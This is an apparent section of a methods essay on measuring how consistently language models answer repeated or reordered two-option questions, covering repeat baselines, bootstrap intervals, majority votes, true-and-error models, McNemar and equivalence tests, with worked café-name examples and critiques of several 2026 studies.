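Repeating one question fifty times gives a lot of information about that question but little about others, which affects the confidence interval around an average. Yagubyan collected 1,450 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, fifty on each of 29 questions, with an average flip rate of 13.3%. Treating the verdicts as independent observations would give a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15%. The published interval, 7.7% to 19.4%, is more than three times as wide and is about what resampling whole questions produces.

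To resample this way, a script draws 29 questions at random from the original 29, allowing repeats, and takes all fifty verdicts for each question drawn. It recalculates the average, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a preference study, the script should draw pairs of options and keep every repeat and presentation of a pair together. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to search agents by resampling whole groups of related questions. Once each pair has a fair number of repeats, the main way to narrow the interval is to add pairs.

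Foster reports an extreme example of dependent replies. In one version of a two-player game, the open model Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Half the prompts listed one action first and half listed the other, so each action's pooled share was exactly one half. Treating the replies as independent would give that share a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, as if the model had chosen at random each time. Foster therefore calculated his standard errors by prompt version, and there were only twelve versions.

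### *The Coin Flip Judge?* in detail

Yagubyan's headline flip rate of 13.6% averages very uneven results. The median across questions was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. Coding, writing and reasoning questions produced most of the disagreement. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini reached 56%, which was possible only because it could also declare a tie instead of choosing one of the two answers. A tie was its most common verdict on that question, given in 22 of the 50 trials.

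The flip rates that Yagubyan reports for individual questions imply that two trials of the same question would differ at least 18% of the time on average. Yagubyan's conclusion that roughly one verdict in seven would change on a rerun is too low because it treats the flip rate as the rate of disagreement between two runs.

The paper is also unclear about what counts as the same verdict. The script shuffled the two answers between trials, so "A" could mean either the first answer shown or a particular answer regardless of position. The analysis of position bias defines "A" as the first answer shown, but the limitations section uses "Response A" for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini.

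The results fit counting by content much better. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all fifty trials on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14, although the figures in the main text are 8 and 10. If "A" meant the first answer shown, the judges would have had to pick the first position in all fifty trials on some questions and the second position in all fifty on others, regardless of which answer was there. A consistent preference for one answer is a simpler explanation.

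If Yagubyan did count by content, the finding that GPT-4o-mini favoured "A" on 72% of questions would show a preference for answers written by GPT-4o-mini and would not measure position bias. The 13.6% flip rate would also include any position bias, so the rate for identical requests could be much lower.

At temperature zero, with ten trials per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A little of that drop comes from using ten trials instead of fifty. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but position bias could also account for some of them if the order of the options was still changing between trials.

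Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten questions, with twenty trials each. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Yagubyan describes the prompts as equivalent, but only the second included an instruction to think step by step. On closely balanced questions, the most common verdict would also sometimes change by chance.

To find out how many trials a stable majority needs, Yagubyan repeatedly drew small samples from the 50 verdicts and checked whether the majority in each sample matched the majority of all 50. Samples of one trial matched 86.6% of the time on average, samples of 3 reached 90%, and samples of 11 reached 95%. For the 15 questions with average flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 were not enough for 95%.

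Eleven repeats is therefore a poor rule for any particular question, because the number needed depends on p, the probability that a single answer picks the favoured option. If p = 0.9, three repeats give a 97% chance that the majority picks that option, but if p = 0.6, it takes about 65 repeats to reach 95%. The comparison is with the judge's own majority, so it measures only how stable the verdict is, although the paper calls the mismatches "incorrect".

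Yagubyan also argues that choosing between two answers exaggerates small differences, because the judges often picked clear winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points. But the judges were allowed to declare a tie, and the scores were bunched near the top of the ten-point scale. The direct comparison may therefore have picked up real differences that the scores were too coarse to show.

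### One set of replays, three scores

The agreement score also depends on what has to match. When Zhu and Zhang replayed 100 requests the next day, the complete ranking matched in 78 cases (0.78) and the top-ranked solution matched in 95 (0.95). Of the 4,500 pairs of solutions, 4,436 kept the same order (0.986).

The reversals were concentrated in 22 rankings. Half of those differed by one swap between neighbours, and the others had between two and eleven reversed pairs each. If the reversals had been spread independently over all the pairs, only about 53% of the rankings would have stayed intact, and the gap would have been even wider.

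Zhu and Zhang committed in advance to measuring agreement on the complete ranking, with a pass mark of 0.99, so they could not switch to a more flattering score afterwards. They recommend choosing the unit that the conclusion will depend on. A developer who uses only the winning solution needs only the top choice to be stable. For someone studying preferences between two options, the pair is the natural unit, but 0.986 does not measure how consistently the judge would answer a pairwise query, because it ranked all ten solutions at once.

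## What complete and partial agreement show

Suppose a tester sends the café query five times and the model picks Copper Kettle every time. These replies do not rule out random choice at the usual 5% level. A model that picks either café with equal probability gives five matching replies with probability 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, where the factor of two is included because all five replies could also have been Blue Door. For six matching replies the probability is 0.031, so six is the smallest number that rules out random choice at that level.

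### When every repeat agrees

A tester who named Copper Kettle before collecting any data can go further and put an upper limit on the chance of the other answer. If each reply picks Blue Door with probability q, then N Copper Kettles in a row have probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95% limit is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Matching repeats | Upper limit on the chance of the other answer | Unanimous pairs expected among 100 coin-flip pairs |
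|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 6.3 |
| 6 | 39% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 14% | under 0.001 |
| 50 | 6% | under 0.001 |

After ten matching replies, the model might still pick the other answer, Blue Door, one time in four. From about twenty repeats onwards, the 95% upper limit on that chance is close to 3/N, where N is the number of matching replies, so it takes about 300 to support a claim that the chance is below 1%.

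The last column matters when a study covers many pairs. If a model chooses at random, with equal odds, on all 100 pairs and the tester asks about each pair five times, the answers will be unanimous for about six pairs. A tester who reports only those pairs will present random choices as firm preferences. Asking eight times brings the expected number of unanimous pairs below one, and asking twelve times brings the chance of seeing any below 5%.

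Studies often ask each question only three times, and a fair coin would give three matching replies a quarter of the time. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, asked five models which of two Italian options was closer in meaning to a target, where either the options or the target were invented words. Across models and prompts, the share of items with three matching answers ranged from 16% to 60%. If the replies to an item are independent and the probability p of choosing a given option stays fixed, the expected share is at least 25%, so the lowest figures look like random choices that happened to match less often than expected.

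Their three runs may not have been exact repeats, though. One model, Minerva-7B, ran on local hardware with greedy decoding, which should return almost the same answers every time. Yet only 49% to 58% of its items were unanimous. Some of its replies were unusable, but too few to explain the gap. Something in the requests probably changed between runs.

Complete agreement at a low temperature shows which option the model scores higher, but not by how much, because a low temperature magnifies small leads. If a model prints its letter immediately, twenty matching replies at a temperature of 0.1 are compatible with a choice probability of only 55% at a temperature of 1. Researchers who test at a temperature near zero can therefore report that the model picks Copper Kettle, but they need other evidence to show that the preference is strong.

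Repeats can also agree when the model has no preference between the options, for example because the reply is cached or the model always answers "A". If the prompt allows "cannot decide" and the model gives that answer twenty times, the agreement is complete but doesn't show which café name the model favours. If the parser records those refusals as option A, the problem is worse because the results look like a preference.

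Foster found near-complete agreement where the payoffs gave the models no reason to prefer either option. In one version of his two-player game, the two actions differed only in the letters labelling them and their order on the page. All six models reasoned before answering, and in one of the two roles each of them chose the first-listed action in more than 96% of replies.

### Four explanations for a split

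Suppose ten repeats return Copper Kettle seven times and Blue Door three times. The model may be nearly indifferent, with random sampling deciding each answer. Or it may clearly favour Copper Kettle but sometimes answer incorrectly, for instance by choosing Copper Kettle in its reasoning and then printing the letter for Blue Door.

Alternatively, the model may reason differently on different runs. In some runs it might consider how cosy a name sounds and firmly choose Copper Kettle, while in others it might consider which name is easier to remember and choose Blue Door just as firmly. The model may also be varying its answers on purpose.

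If slips cause the disagreement between repeats, the model still has a firm preference, which more repeats can reveal. If the model is nearly indifferent, there is little preference to find. If its reasoning varies from one repeat to the next, a prompt that mentions memorability could turn a 70% majority for Copper Kettle into a majority for Blue Door.

Economists have similar competing explanations for why a person gives different answers to the same question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, sort the theories into three classes: the person's preferences change from moment to moment, the preferences are stable but the person sometimes fails to choose the better option, or the person mixes answers deliberately.

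This scheme has no separate class for near-indifference, partly because near-indifference overlaps with error. In one theory that Agranov and Ortoleva test, a person gathers noisy evidence until it passes a threshold for one option. The closer the two options are in value, the more often the evidence reaches the wrong threshold first, so under this theory error and near-indifference differ only in degree.

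Counting replies cannot show which of the four explanations is right. When every request is fresh, each reply is a separate draw with the same probability p, and all four explanations can produce p = 0.7. A seven-to-three split is then equally likely under each.

### Separating slips from changes of mind

Psychologists can sometimes separate slips from changes of mind, because a person's preference usually lasts longer than a single answer. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models*, had students choose between gambles in blocks of trials, each containing two very similar versions of a problem mixed in with other choices. In their true-and-error model, a person keeps one true preference throughout a block but may change it between blocks, and each answer has an independent chance e, below one half, of being a slip.

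In one problem, gamble G was better than gamble F by a plain standard: whatever sum a person hoped to win, G gave at least as good a chance of winning that much, and for some sums a better one. Let p_F be the share of blocks in which the person truly prefers F. If both versions have the same error rate, the chance of choosing F twice is

P(FF) = p_F(1 − e)² + (1 − p_F)e².

The first term covers a person who prefers F and makes no slip, and the second covers a person who prefers G and slips twice. A mismatch between the two answers takes exactly one slip, whichever gamble the person prefers, so

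P(mismatch) = 2e(1 − e).

Since p_F does not appear in this equation, we can calculate the error rate, e, from the mismatch rate alone. If the answers differ in 32% of blocks, e is 0.2. Someone who never truly preferred F would then choose it twice in 0.2² = 4% of blocks, so choosing F twice much more often than that is evidence of a real preference for F.

Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate the method with two invented participants who each complete twenty blocks, choosing twice per block. Jane chooses F in 13 of her 40 answers and Joe in 12 of his. Jane's two answers differ in nine blocks, which puts the slip rate e at 0.34. Slips alone should then give her about 2.3 blocks with F twice. She has two, so her answers fit someone who always preferred G. Joe's two answers differ in only four blocks, which puts his e at 0.11. Slips should then almost never make him choose F twice, yet he does so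 in four blocks. Under the model, he truly preferred F an estimated 24% of the time.

The model does not fit a third participant, Jake. His answers to the two versions differ in 16 of 20 blocks, and in 14 of those he switches in the same direction. Random slips should go in both directions equally often and cause mismatches in fewer than half the blocks. The better and worse gambles swapped positions between versions, so a habit of choosing one position would produce a pattern like Jake's.

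Of the 102 real participants, 67 chose the worse gamble in both versions more often than they chose the better one in both. On the true-and-error account, these people preferred the worse gamble in most blocks, rather than choosing it only by mistake.

The method does not carry over directly to fresh requests, because two requests to a language model do not share a passing state of mind. Suppose the model's reasoning favours Copper Kettle in a share w of requests, and it then slips with probability e when printing the letter. The choice probability is

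p = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e.

p = 0.8 can come from a constant preference with 20% slips (w = 1, e = 0.2), from varied reasoning with no slips (w = 0.8, e = 0), or from a mix of the two, such as w = 0.9 and e = 0.125. Two repeats match with probability 0.68 in all three cases, so repeating the identical request more times would not distinguish them.

With an open model, a tester can save each passage of reasoning and sample the final letter from it several times. If letters from the same passage differ, the model is inconsistent in choosing the final letter. If they differ only between passages, the cause lies in the reasoning. Asking twice in one conversation is a poor substitute because the second answer can copy the first. Commercial services may not allow resampling from saved reasoning. The three providers Foster used returned only summaries of their models' reasoning.

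Later versions of the human model relax some of its assumptions. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) fits two error rates to each problem, so slips away from one option can be more common than slips away from the other. In *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020), true preferences drift over time. There is no obvious reason to expect such drift across fresh requests to a fixed model, although a provider may change the model during a study.

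The error rate may also include behaviour that isn't random. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, show that the term economists often read as noise in a person's choices also includes systematic behaviour that the assumed form of preference cannot describe. A tester who pools both orders of the café query and then estimates e would make the same mistake, by counting a tendency to choose the first option as random error.

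### How often people change their answers

A model's repeat agreement can be compared with that of people. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between pairs of monetary gambles, with each pair shown four times. Two answers by the same person to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 pairs twelve times over three days, and the rate was 76.0%. The paper also cites rates of 89.8% and 79% from earlier work.

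If p were the same for every pair and person, agreement of 80.7% and 76.0% would correspond to p of about 0.89 and 0.86. Both averages depend on exclusions. Spicer and colleagues removed people who often failed to pick an obviously better gamble, which probably raised the agreement. They then also dropped the choices that included an obviously better gamble, which probably lowered it.

People also change during an experiment in ways that a model answering fresh requests should not. Agreement rose with practice and was lower between answers given further apart. Repeating the other questions in the same order made no difference to agreement. Judged by the gambles' average payouts, the participants' choices did not improve as they became more repeatable, and in the first experiment they got slightly worse.

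A language model with a repeat agreement of 0.8 would therefore not be unusually inconsistent by human standards. A proper comparison would have to give people and the model the same gambles, since either can appear consistent on easy questions. In the first experiment, people repeated their choices more often when the gambles differed more in average payout. The second experiment found mixed evidence for this.

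People also seem to vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same questions three times, first spread out without warning and later three in a row with the repetition announced. In the spread-out version, 90% of participants varied some of their answers, and 71% still did so when the repeats came in a row. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Nearly all the variation occurred in questions where neither gamble was clearly better.

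The 71% figure is more informative because forgetting or a change of mood is unlikely to explain why answers vary across three repeats in quick succession. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who reported varying their consecutive answers said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion assumes preferences stay fixed during consecutive repeats. If preferences can shift that quickly, the same data would fit the theory of changing preferences.

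### Whether a language model can randomise on purpose

A language model's split answers are less likely to come from deliberate mixing, because Foster found that models mix badly even when told to. He tested six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins more if the two choices match and the other wins more if they differ. Opponents can exploit a player whose choices are predictable, so under game theory each player should mix choices randomly.

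Foster varied the first player's prize for matching on Top, one of the two actions. The first player's recommended mix stays at half and half whatever the prize, because the mix has to make the opponent indifferent and the opponent's prizes do not change. When the prize was largest, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Humans in the original experiment chose it 96% of the time.

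Foster read a random sample of the reasoning and found that all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 calculated the recommended probabilities, then argued for a single action instead of using them. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it ought to be flipping a coin, but chose Top because it had to pick something.

In a second task, which had no opponent, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. When the stated probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960. When told to choose with equal probability, Luna picked the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked it 51% of the time, but that figure averages 35% when that letter came first and 67% when it came second.

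If one of these models tried to split its answers seven to three, it would therefore be unlikely to succeed and would more likely give the same answer all ten times. The splits in ordinary preference tests probably come from word sampling instead. However, Foster tested only six models, and none of his prompts asked for a preference.

A tool that supplied random numbers reduced the average gap between the stated and observed probabilities from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Testers who let a model run code should log its tool calls, because the model could be using random numbers to mix its answers deliberately.

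Foster also tried showing the models their own earlier choices. When the stated probabilities were equal, five of the six models then switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent draws would have produced an even split in about twelve. A café query doesn't request a mix, so the effect there could be smaller. But if earlier answers stay in the conversation, an even split may result from the model balancing its answers.

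### How an average hides the pattern

Very different sets of answers can have the same average agreement, even when that average is accurate. An average repeat agreement of 0.82 arises if the model picks its favoured option with p = 0.9 on every pair. It also arises if the model always gives the same answer on 64% of the pairs and picks each option at random half the time on the other 36%, since 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. The true-and-error equation gives an error rate of 0.1 in both cases, but in the second the rate is actually 0 for 64% of the pairs and 0.5 for the rest.

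| | Every pair has p = 0.9 | 64% certain, 36% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Average repeat agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| All three repeats match | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All four repeats match | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| Four repeats split two to two | 0.049 | 0.135 |
| All ten repeats match | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A tester cannot tell the two cases apart with three repeats per pair, however many pairs the study includes. Three replies either all match or split two to one, so the share of unanimous pairs is always 1 − 1.5(1 − A), where A is the average agreement. Four replies can also split evenly, so the share of unanimous pairs then adds information beyond A.

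Even with four repeats, the share of unanimous pairs differs so little between the two cases that a study would need roughly 2,000 pairs to detect the difference reliably. The number of 2–2 splits is more useful. Among 100 pairs, the tester should expect about five such splits if every pair has p = 0.9, and 13 or 14 if a third of the pairs are coin flips. With ten repeats, the share of unanimous pairs is enough to tell the two cases apart.

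Real results are unlikely to match either case exactly, so a tester should publish the count for each pair as well as the average. Yagubyan's judges were closer to the second case, with very low flip rates on most questions and high rates on a minority.

Averaging over presentations can hide just as much. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 was given twelve prompts that differed only in letters and order. When it answered immediately, the share of replies choosing the action called Left ranged from 2.5% for one prompt to 97.5% for three others. The overall share was 39.8%, which on its own would suggest a mild preference for the other action.

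### What a majority vote repairs

Many studies deal with partial agreement by recording only the most common answer. If a single reply picks the favoured option with probability p = 0.7, the majority of eleven replies picks it 92% of the time. The recorded results also become much more repeatable. Two single replies match with probability 0.58, compared with 0.86 for two separate eleven-reply majorities.

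Voting helps less on the pairs whose answers vary most. At p = 0.55, a majority of eleven votes picks the favoured side only 63% of the time, and at p = 0.5 neither side is favoured. The vote still produces a winner for every pair. In the example where 36% of pairs are coin flips, another run would reverse the winner for about half of those pairs.

This affects how to read the Italian study, in which Chen and colleagues reduced each model's three answers to a majority vote before comparing it with individual people's choices. When both options were invented words, the models mostly matched people at close to the chance rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may not use the same word-part cues as people. But if a model picks between the two options at random, its majority vote over three runs is also random and will match people half the time, whatever cues the model has picked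 up. Because so many items lacked unanimous answers, random variation could have hidden a weak sensitivity to those cues.

A majority vote also discards the size of the lead. Six votes out of eleven and eleven out of eleven both become one win, and a ranking built from the wins treats them as equal evidence. A researcher who wants to measure strength of preference should fit the ranking to the counts instead. The counts are also more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot only once, because if the model gives the majority answer with probability p = 0.7, three users in ten get the other answer.

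Voting reduces only the variation between repeats, so it strengthens any bias they share. If a model has no preference between two café names but picks the first-listed one 70% of the time, the majority vote over eleven repeats will be for the first-listed name 92% of the time.

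## Comparing an invariance test with ordinary repeat variation

Suppose a tester asks a model about 100 pairs of café names, then asks again with the names in the opposite order, and the model's choice changes on ten pairs. The order may not have caused all ten changes, because some choices would probably have changed even if the tester had repeated the original requests exactly. To interpret the ten changes, the tester needs the repeat baseline, which is the agreement between identical requests.

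### How much disagreement the swap adds

Let p be the probability that the model picks Copper Kettle in the original order, and q the probability that it picks Copper Kettle after the swap. Two replies, one from each order, agree if both pick Copper Kettle or both pick Blue Door, which has probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Two repeats in the original order agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two repeats in the swapped order agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The repeat baseline is the average of these two figures. Subtracting the agreement across orders leaves

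½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²] − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the baseline is (0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 0.67 and the agreement across orders is 0.58. The gap is 0.09, which equals (p − q)². A tester without a baseline would see 42% of choices change and might attribute all of these changes to the order, although 33% of choices would have changed between identical requests.

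If the swap has no effect, the gap is zero however random the model is. A model with p = 0.6 in both orders changes its choice 48% of the time with or without a swap.

The gap is the square of the shift in choice probability, so it looks small even when the shift is large. A shift of ten percentage points gives a gap of only 0.01. The square root of the average gap over many pairs gives a typical size for the shift, but not how the shifts are distributed across pairs. An average gap of 0.04 could come from a 20-point shift on every pair, or from a 40-point shift on a quarter of them and no shift on the rest.

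The tester needs at least two repeats of each presentation to estimate the gap. Suppose Copper Kettle wins nine of ten repeats in the original order and six of ten after the swap. Comparing each reply only with the others in the same order gives repeat agreements of 0.80 and 0.47, which average 0.63. Agreement between the two orders is 0.58, so the gap is 0.05. Squaring the observed 30-point difference would give 0.09, which is too high on average because chance contributes to that difference. The estimate for a single pair can be negative, and the tester should keep negative values when averaging over pairs because dropping them would make the average too high.

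If the prompt also allows a tie, the gap becomes half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities of each answer.

### Why repeating only the original is not enough

It is cheaper to repeat only the original presentation and use its agreement as the baseline. The gap is then

p² + (1 − p)² − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (p − q)(2p − 1),

which can be too large, zero or negative when the two presentations plainly differ.

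| Original order (p) | Swapped order (q) | Agreement across orders | Gap, both orders repeated | Gap, only original repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the model is less decisive in the original order than after the swap. Its replies in the original order therefore agree less often with each other than with the swapped replies, and the tester would wrongly conclude that order makes no difference.

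Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this baseline. They gave six models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person in the line was in front of another. They then reworded some statements ("Bob is behind Amy"), shuffled the list and asked again. The answers are yes or no, so the same formulas apply. Across 1,800 questions, GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions 85.7% of the time. When they sent the original prompt twice, its answers agreed 93.7% of the time. For all six models, agreement between versions was 5.9 to 11.1 percentage points lower than agreement between repeats.

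These gaps are good evidence that the rewording matters, because they would be close to zero if it had no effect. Their size is harder to interpret because, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, a model may be more uncertain under one version than the other. They also acknowledge that repeating both versions would be a stronger test.

They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with reinforcement learning on similar puzzles. In the better of two training runs, its repeat agreement rose from 64.8% to 93.7% and its agreement across versions from 57.3% to 73.3%, so the gap widened from 7.5 to 20.4 points. The gap could have widened because the model became more decisive, even if it became no more sensitive to wording. By this method, a drop in the probability of choosing an option from 60% to 40% produces a gap of 4 points, while an equal drop from 90% to 70% produces a gap of 16 points.

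Even an imperfect baseline helps prevent ordinary repeat variation from being mistaken for an effect of the change being tested. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the statements without rewording them, 8.9% of GPT-5's answers changed. Since 6.3% changed between identical prompts, the shuffle added less than three percentage points.

### Eight identical requests against eight reordered ones

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, sent 1,700 multiple-choice questions to each model eight times in the original order and compared the results with eight requests in varying orders (the original, its reverse and six random shuffles). A question counted as changed if the model picked at least two different options over the eight requests. The number of changed questions rises with the number of requests, so it was important to use eight in both conditions.

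The main subject was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. With the options in the same order, the two versions of Jev changed their choice on about 15% and 16% of questions. Reordering the options raised these rates by 25.8 and 25.9 percentage points. For six ordinary language models, the increase was 2.1 to 7.2 points.

Without the repeat condition, the ranking of the models would be misleading. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its choice on 51.1% of questions when the order changed, more than either version of Jev. But it also changed its choice on 46.3% when the order stayed the same, so reordering added only 4.8 percentage points.

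That small increase is weak evidence that order hardly affects Qwen, though, because a question can count as changed only once. Suppose a model picks one of two options with probability 0.8 in four of the orders and 0.2 in the other four. The order reverses its preference, but eight identical requests would already produce a changed choice 83% of the time, so varying the order can raise that rate by only 17 points. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the same reversal would raise the rate by 92 points. The comparison is fairer for GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were nearly as repeatable as Jev with the order fixed but changed their choices much less than Jev when the order varied.

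The clearest results come from twelve models that other developers built to imitate Jev. They gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on 91.9% to 100% of questions, but reordering the options raised their rates of changed choices by 36.3 to 68.5 percentage points. One model never changed an answer while the order stayed fixed, so repeat variation can't explain any of its changes after reordering.

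Song and colleagues also repeated only the original order, which may not be typical of the others. With the same number of requests, they could have sent each of four orders twice and measured the baseline repeat variation in every order.

### Testing order only on the stable answers

Another approach is to discard the questions on which repeats disagree and run the invariance test on the rest. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, did this in a study of how models describe ethnic communities that live on both sides of a national border. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes-or-no questions in English and Chinese, for 396 combinations of model, language and question. They ran each combination three times at temperature zero, and 331 returned the same yes or no every time. They then changed the instruction from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" and asked again. Of the 331 stable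 answers, 328 stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues explain that a single mismatch between the two versions could be ordinary variation, so they compared only questions that had shown none. This is a reasonable way to check whether word order reverses firm answers. The answers matched in 328 of 331 cases, which is good evidence that it rarely does.

The filter also removes the questions where an order effect would show most. At temperature zero, a slight bias towards the first-named answer changes the reply only if the model's scores for the two answers are nearly tied. The filter tends to exclude these near-ties because small numerical differences on the server can make their repeats differ. It also tends to remove order-sensitive questions when the decoder samples at random. A question with p = 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other has only a 37% chance of giving three matching replies and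 staying in the test.

The filter also removed more of DeepSeek's questions (53 of 198) than GPT-5.1's (12 of 198), and all three changed answers came from DeepSeek. The 99.1% figure therefore shows little about the questions on which DeepSeek was undecided. A tester could keep all 396 questions by sending both versions of each one several times and calculating the difference in how often the model chose each option.

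*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that order effects are concentrated among close calls. Jev compared the answers in 1,850 pairs, and swapping their order reversed 95 verdicts. Jev gave only three of those 95 verdicts a probability of 0.9 or more.

Li and colleagues sent exact repeats for only 48 examples, 32 of them pairs. If about 5% of verdicts also reversed on exact repeats, a tester would expect only two or three reversals among the 48, too few for a useful baseline. The repeats should cover the same pairs as the swaps, or a random sample large enough to estimate the reversal rate.

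### When rephrased prompts seem to agree better than identical ones

In their study of chatbots' answers about bird flu, Dalla Pria and colleagues found that GPT-5 seemed more consistent when they rephrased a question than when they repeated it exactly. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 for identical prompts and 0.962 for rephrased ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0003). Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968 and 0.966.

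The likely explanation is that Dalla Pria and colleagues calculated the two scores differently. For identical prompts, they compared single answers. For rephrased prompts, they compared the averages of the 30 answers to each phrasing, and averaging cancels most of the random variation. They acknowledge that averaging may raise the score and warn against comparing it with scores from other methods, but their significance test makes such a comparison.

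A rough calculation that corrects for averaging reverses the finding. GPT-5's averages should score about 0.997 if answers vary as much under each phrasing as under the original and rephrasing doesn't change the answers' meaning, but they score only 0.962. After the correction, the estimated similarity between single answers to different phrasings is about 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.94 for Gemini, each below that model's repeat score.

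The same mistake is easy to make with choices between two options. Majority votes are usually more repeatable than single replies, so a tester who compares majority votes across wordings with single replies to identical prompts could wrongly conclude that rewording makes the model more consistent. The tester has to use either majority votes or single replies for both measurements.

### Testing for a shift in one direction

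The gap shows that choice probabilities changed, but not whether the changes favour one side. McNemar's test checks for this using only the pairs whose answers changed.

In the café test, let X be the name listed first in the original order and Y the other name. A switch from X to Y after the swap means the model picked the first-listed name both times, while a switch from Y to X means it picked the second-listed name both times. These switches have probabilities p(1 − q) and q(1 − p), where p and q are now the probabilities of picking X before and after the swap, and their difference is p − q. When the swap has no effect, random variation produces both kinds of switch equally often, so the test needs no separate repeat baseline.

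Suppose 20 of 100 pairs change, and in 15 of those the model picked the first-listed name both times. The tester can treat this like 15 heads in 20 coin tosses. A result at least that uneven, in either direction, has a probability of 0.041, which is evidence of a pull towards the first position. For larger counts b and c of the two kinds of switch, a common approximation is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

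and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes one reply per presentation for each pair. A tester with ten repeats per pair should not enter them as ten separate pairs, and should resample whole pairs instead.

McNemar's test can miss large changes that cancel out. If a new wording raises the probability of X by 30 points on half the pairs and lowers it by 30 points on the other half, the average of p − q is zero and the test detects no change. The average of (p − q)² is still 0.09, so the comparison with repeats would detect the change.

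Something similar may have happened with GPT-5-mini in the logic puzzles. It was right on 70.0% of the original questions and 72.0% of the reworded ones. It answered 278 questions correctly only in the original version and 314 only in the reworded version, so the formula gives 2.1, which is not significant. Yet 32.9% of its answers changed. Jiang and Zhai present this as instability that similar accuracy scores can hide. But in their own repeat test, 24.9% of the model's answers changed between identical prompts, so about three quarters of the changes would probably have happened without any rewording. The remaining eight percentage points suggest that rewording helped on some questions and hurt on others.

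### Why "no significant difference" does not show invariance

Sun and colleagues report that McNemar's test found no significant shift for any combination of model and language. However, no combination had more than two changed answers, which is too few for the test to find a significant shift. With two changes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. It takes at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level.

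A tester with somewhat more data can have the same problem. Suppose 50 café pairs produce ten changes, seven towards the first position and three towards the second. The p-value is 0.34, and the estimated shift is eight points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +20. The data are therefore consistent with either no position bias or a substantial one.

To support a claim of invariance, the tester has to show that any shift is too small to matter. The tester does this by choosing an equivalence band before collecting the data, such as plus or minus five points, and then showing that the confidence interval lies entirely inside it. If a fifth of the choices change, equally often in each direction, the 95% interval narrows to plus or minus five points at about 300 pairs.

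Significance and equivalence tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. GPT-5-mini's two-point difference on the logic puzzles was not significant, and its interval, about −0.6 to +4.6 points, would fit within a five-point band but not a three-point one. On another set of 4,000 questions, Jiang and Zhai found that GPT-5's accuracy differed between versions by 2.2 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.4. This difference was highly significant, but its interval also fits within a five-point band.

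On that second set, GPT-5-mini's accuracy differed by 7.4 points, which was significant and outside the band. This shows that a tester can't assume invariance on one set of prompts will carry over to another. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the second set included longer lists and placed the reworded statements differently.

Large shifts on individual pairs can also cancel out, leaving the average shift inside the band. To rule this out, a tester needs a second band for the gap between the repeat baseline and the agreement across presentations. If the upper confidence limit for the average gap is below 0.01, the typical shift is below ten points, although a few pairs could still shift much further.

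## Swapping the order and labels of the two options

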